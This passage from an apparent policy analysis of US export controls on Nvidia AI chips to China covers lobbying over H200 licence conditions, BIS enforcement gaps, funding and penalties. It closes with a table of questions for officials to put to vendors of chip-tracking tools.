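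Some companies still had access to officials. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, answered lawmakers' questions on 2 December 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee released a summary. According to the summary, Commerce showed Nvidia its proposed conditions for H200 sales to China in early 2026. Nvidia then asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu for their views, and the Chinese companies suggested edits. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reports that Kessler asked Teter to join a call with US agencies to present the companies' position. It is unclear whether Commerce adopted any of the edits.

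Commerce replied that licensing agencies have long discussed proposed conditions directly with applicants, and that the resulting conditions were rigorous and protected national security, according to Boursorama's *L'avocat de Nvidia affirme que les géants chinois de la technologie*. Such discussions are useful because a buyer knows which customer records it keeps, and officials who never ask may write a condition that nobody can meet. But the H200 terms depend on Chinese buyers to screen and identify their own remote users, so the companies were commenting on how the United States would check them. Their comments also reached officials through a seller that wanted the deal. Commerce could have asked for written answers to factual questions, had its own engineers check them, and decided separately how strict to be.

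The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to interpret and enforce the November 2026 rule, but it said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the work on it. WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. The Treasury runs American sanctions and has long experience of tracing who owns a company, which may be why the rule's customer checks are more fully worked out than its definition of linked data centres. That is a guess, because BIS didn't explain in the announcement who chose the 12 million TPP limit or what technical advice the drafters had.

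Research groups supply much of the remaining evidence, including Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling and IAPS's work on location checks. They depend less on chip sales than Nvidia does, but they also have funders and policy aims. Transformer's article on location checks, for example, quotes a Future of Life Institute expert and discloses that the institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher. Officials should expect the same disclosure from anyone who gives them technical advice.

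### When officials already knew

Lack of technical knowledge in government explains badly worded thresholds better than it explains weak enforcement. At least one member of Congress, Bill Foster, has designed chips, and he says he lacked a written answer from Nvidia about tracking.

A former Commerce employee told CBS News that BIS officers found suspicious activity at sites in Southeast Asia that had received Nvidia chips, but that their directors took no action. BIS then went more than a year without adding a company to the Entity List. Warren's letter cites a Reuters report that BIS held off listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks. Much of this evidence comes from anonymous former staff and political opponents, but the period without additions is a matter of public record. RedState reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said several departments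 supported listing Megaspeed and that Commerce was responsible for doing it.

Trade policy may explain some of the delay. In autumn 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies. China responded within days by limiting access to rare-earth magnets, and cited the rule as one reason. The administration soon suspended the rule as part of a trade truce, a bargain that better information about the subsidiaries would not have changed.

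Money is a separate constraint. Kessler told Congress that enforcement officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle", so a tool that produces more leads won't help until someone can investigate them. In spring 2025 the White House budget office froze $20 million of BIS's funding, 12 percent of its budget, according to Gibson Dunn (2025). Commerce also moved BIS agents to the security detail of its secretary, Howard Lutnick, typically three or four at a time, according to the Atlantic report that RedState summarises. The department acknowledged the temporary assignments and cited threats against Lutnick. Nobody has established whether the assignments delayed a chip investigation. Commerce's inspector general opened a review of BIS's oversight of advanced chips on 20 November 2026.

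The administration can point to a rise in total penalties from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The largest cases Kessler cited involved chipmaking equipment and design software, although BIS agents also helped bring the Super Micro indictment. Peters wants Congress to raise the maximum civil penalty, which is about $374,000 or twice the value of the sale, whichever is higher. A smuggler who expects officials to catch only a small share of shipments might still profit after paying a fine of twice the value of one shipment.

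### Questions to ask a vendor

Companies will offer governments software that locates chips, classifies jobs or screens customers. They often support their claims with a test that had no failures. If a product passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95 percent confidence. Thirty successes are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 10 percent, and it takes about 3,000 to show that the rate is below 0.1 percent. An official should ask for the number of tests, and then for the following:

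| Question | What to look for in the answer |
|---|---|
| What does the product measure, and what do you infer from it? | A separate account of each. A ping measures time, and a power meter measures how hard a chip is working, not why |
| Who could falsify the measurement? | A plain statement of what happens if the owner controls the server or breaks into the chip's secure area |
| Which chips and sites did you test? | The same chip models, and clusters about as large, as those the rule covers |
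| Who tried to defeat it? | Outside testers with time, money and a reward for succeeding |
| How many violations will it miss, and how many honest customers will it flag? | Expected numbers per year for all the chips the rule covers, not one accuracy percentage |
| What happens when a chip is off, in a box or offline? | A time limit for silence, and a way to inspect the chip afterwards |
| Can a customer avoid detection by splitting the work? | A test with many small accounts. Experts consulted by Tang and Tran warned that splitting a job across ten clusters could require a threshold ten times lower, which would affect more lawful users |
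| What else must somebody build or pay for? | The full cost. A location check may need 100 to 500 landmark servers, which at IAPS's estimate of $25,000 each would cost $2.5–12.5 million a year |
| What data leave the site, and who can read them? | The shortest list that answers the legal question, with a date for deletion |
| Who gains if officials believe the claim? | Disclosure of customers, investors and any sales that depend on the rule |
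| Can someone else repeat the test? | Access for an independent laboratory, and permission to publish failures |
| What should an official do after an alert? | A named next step, the evidence it requires and the staff time it takes |
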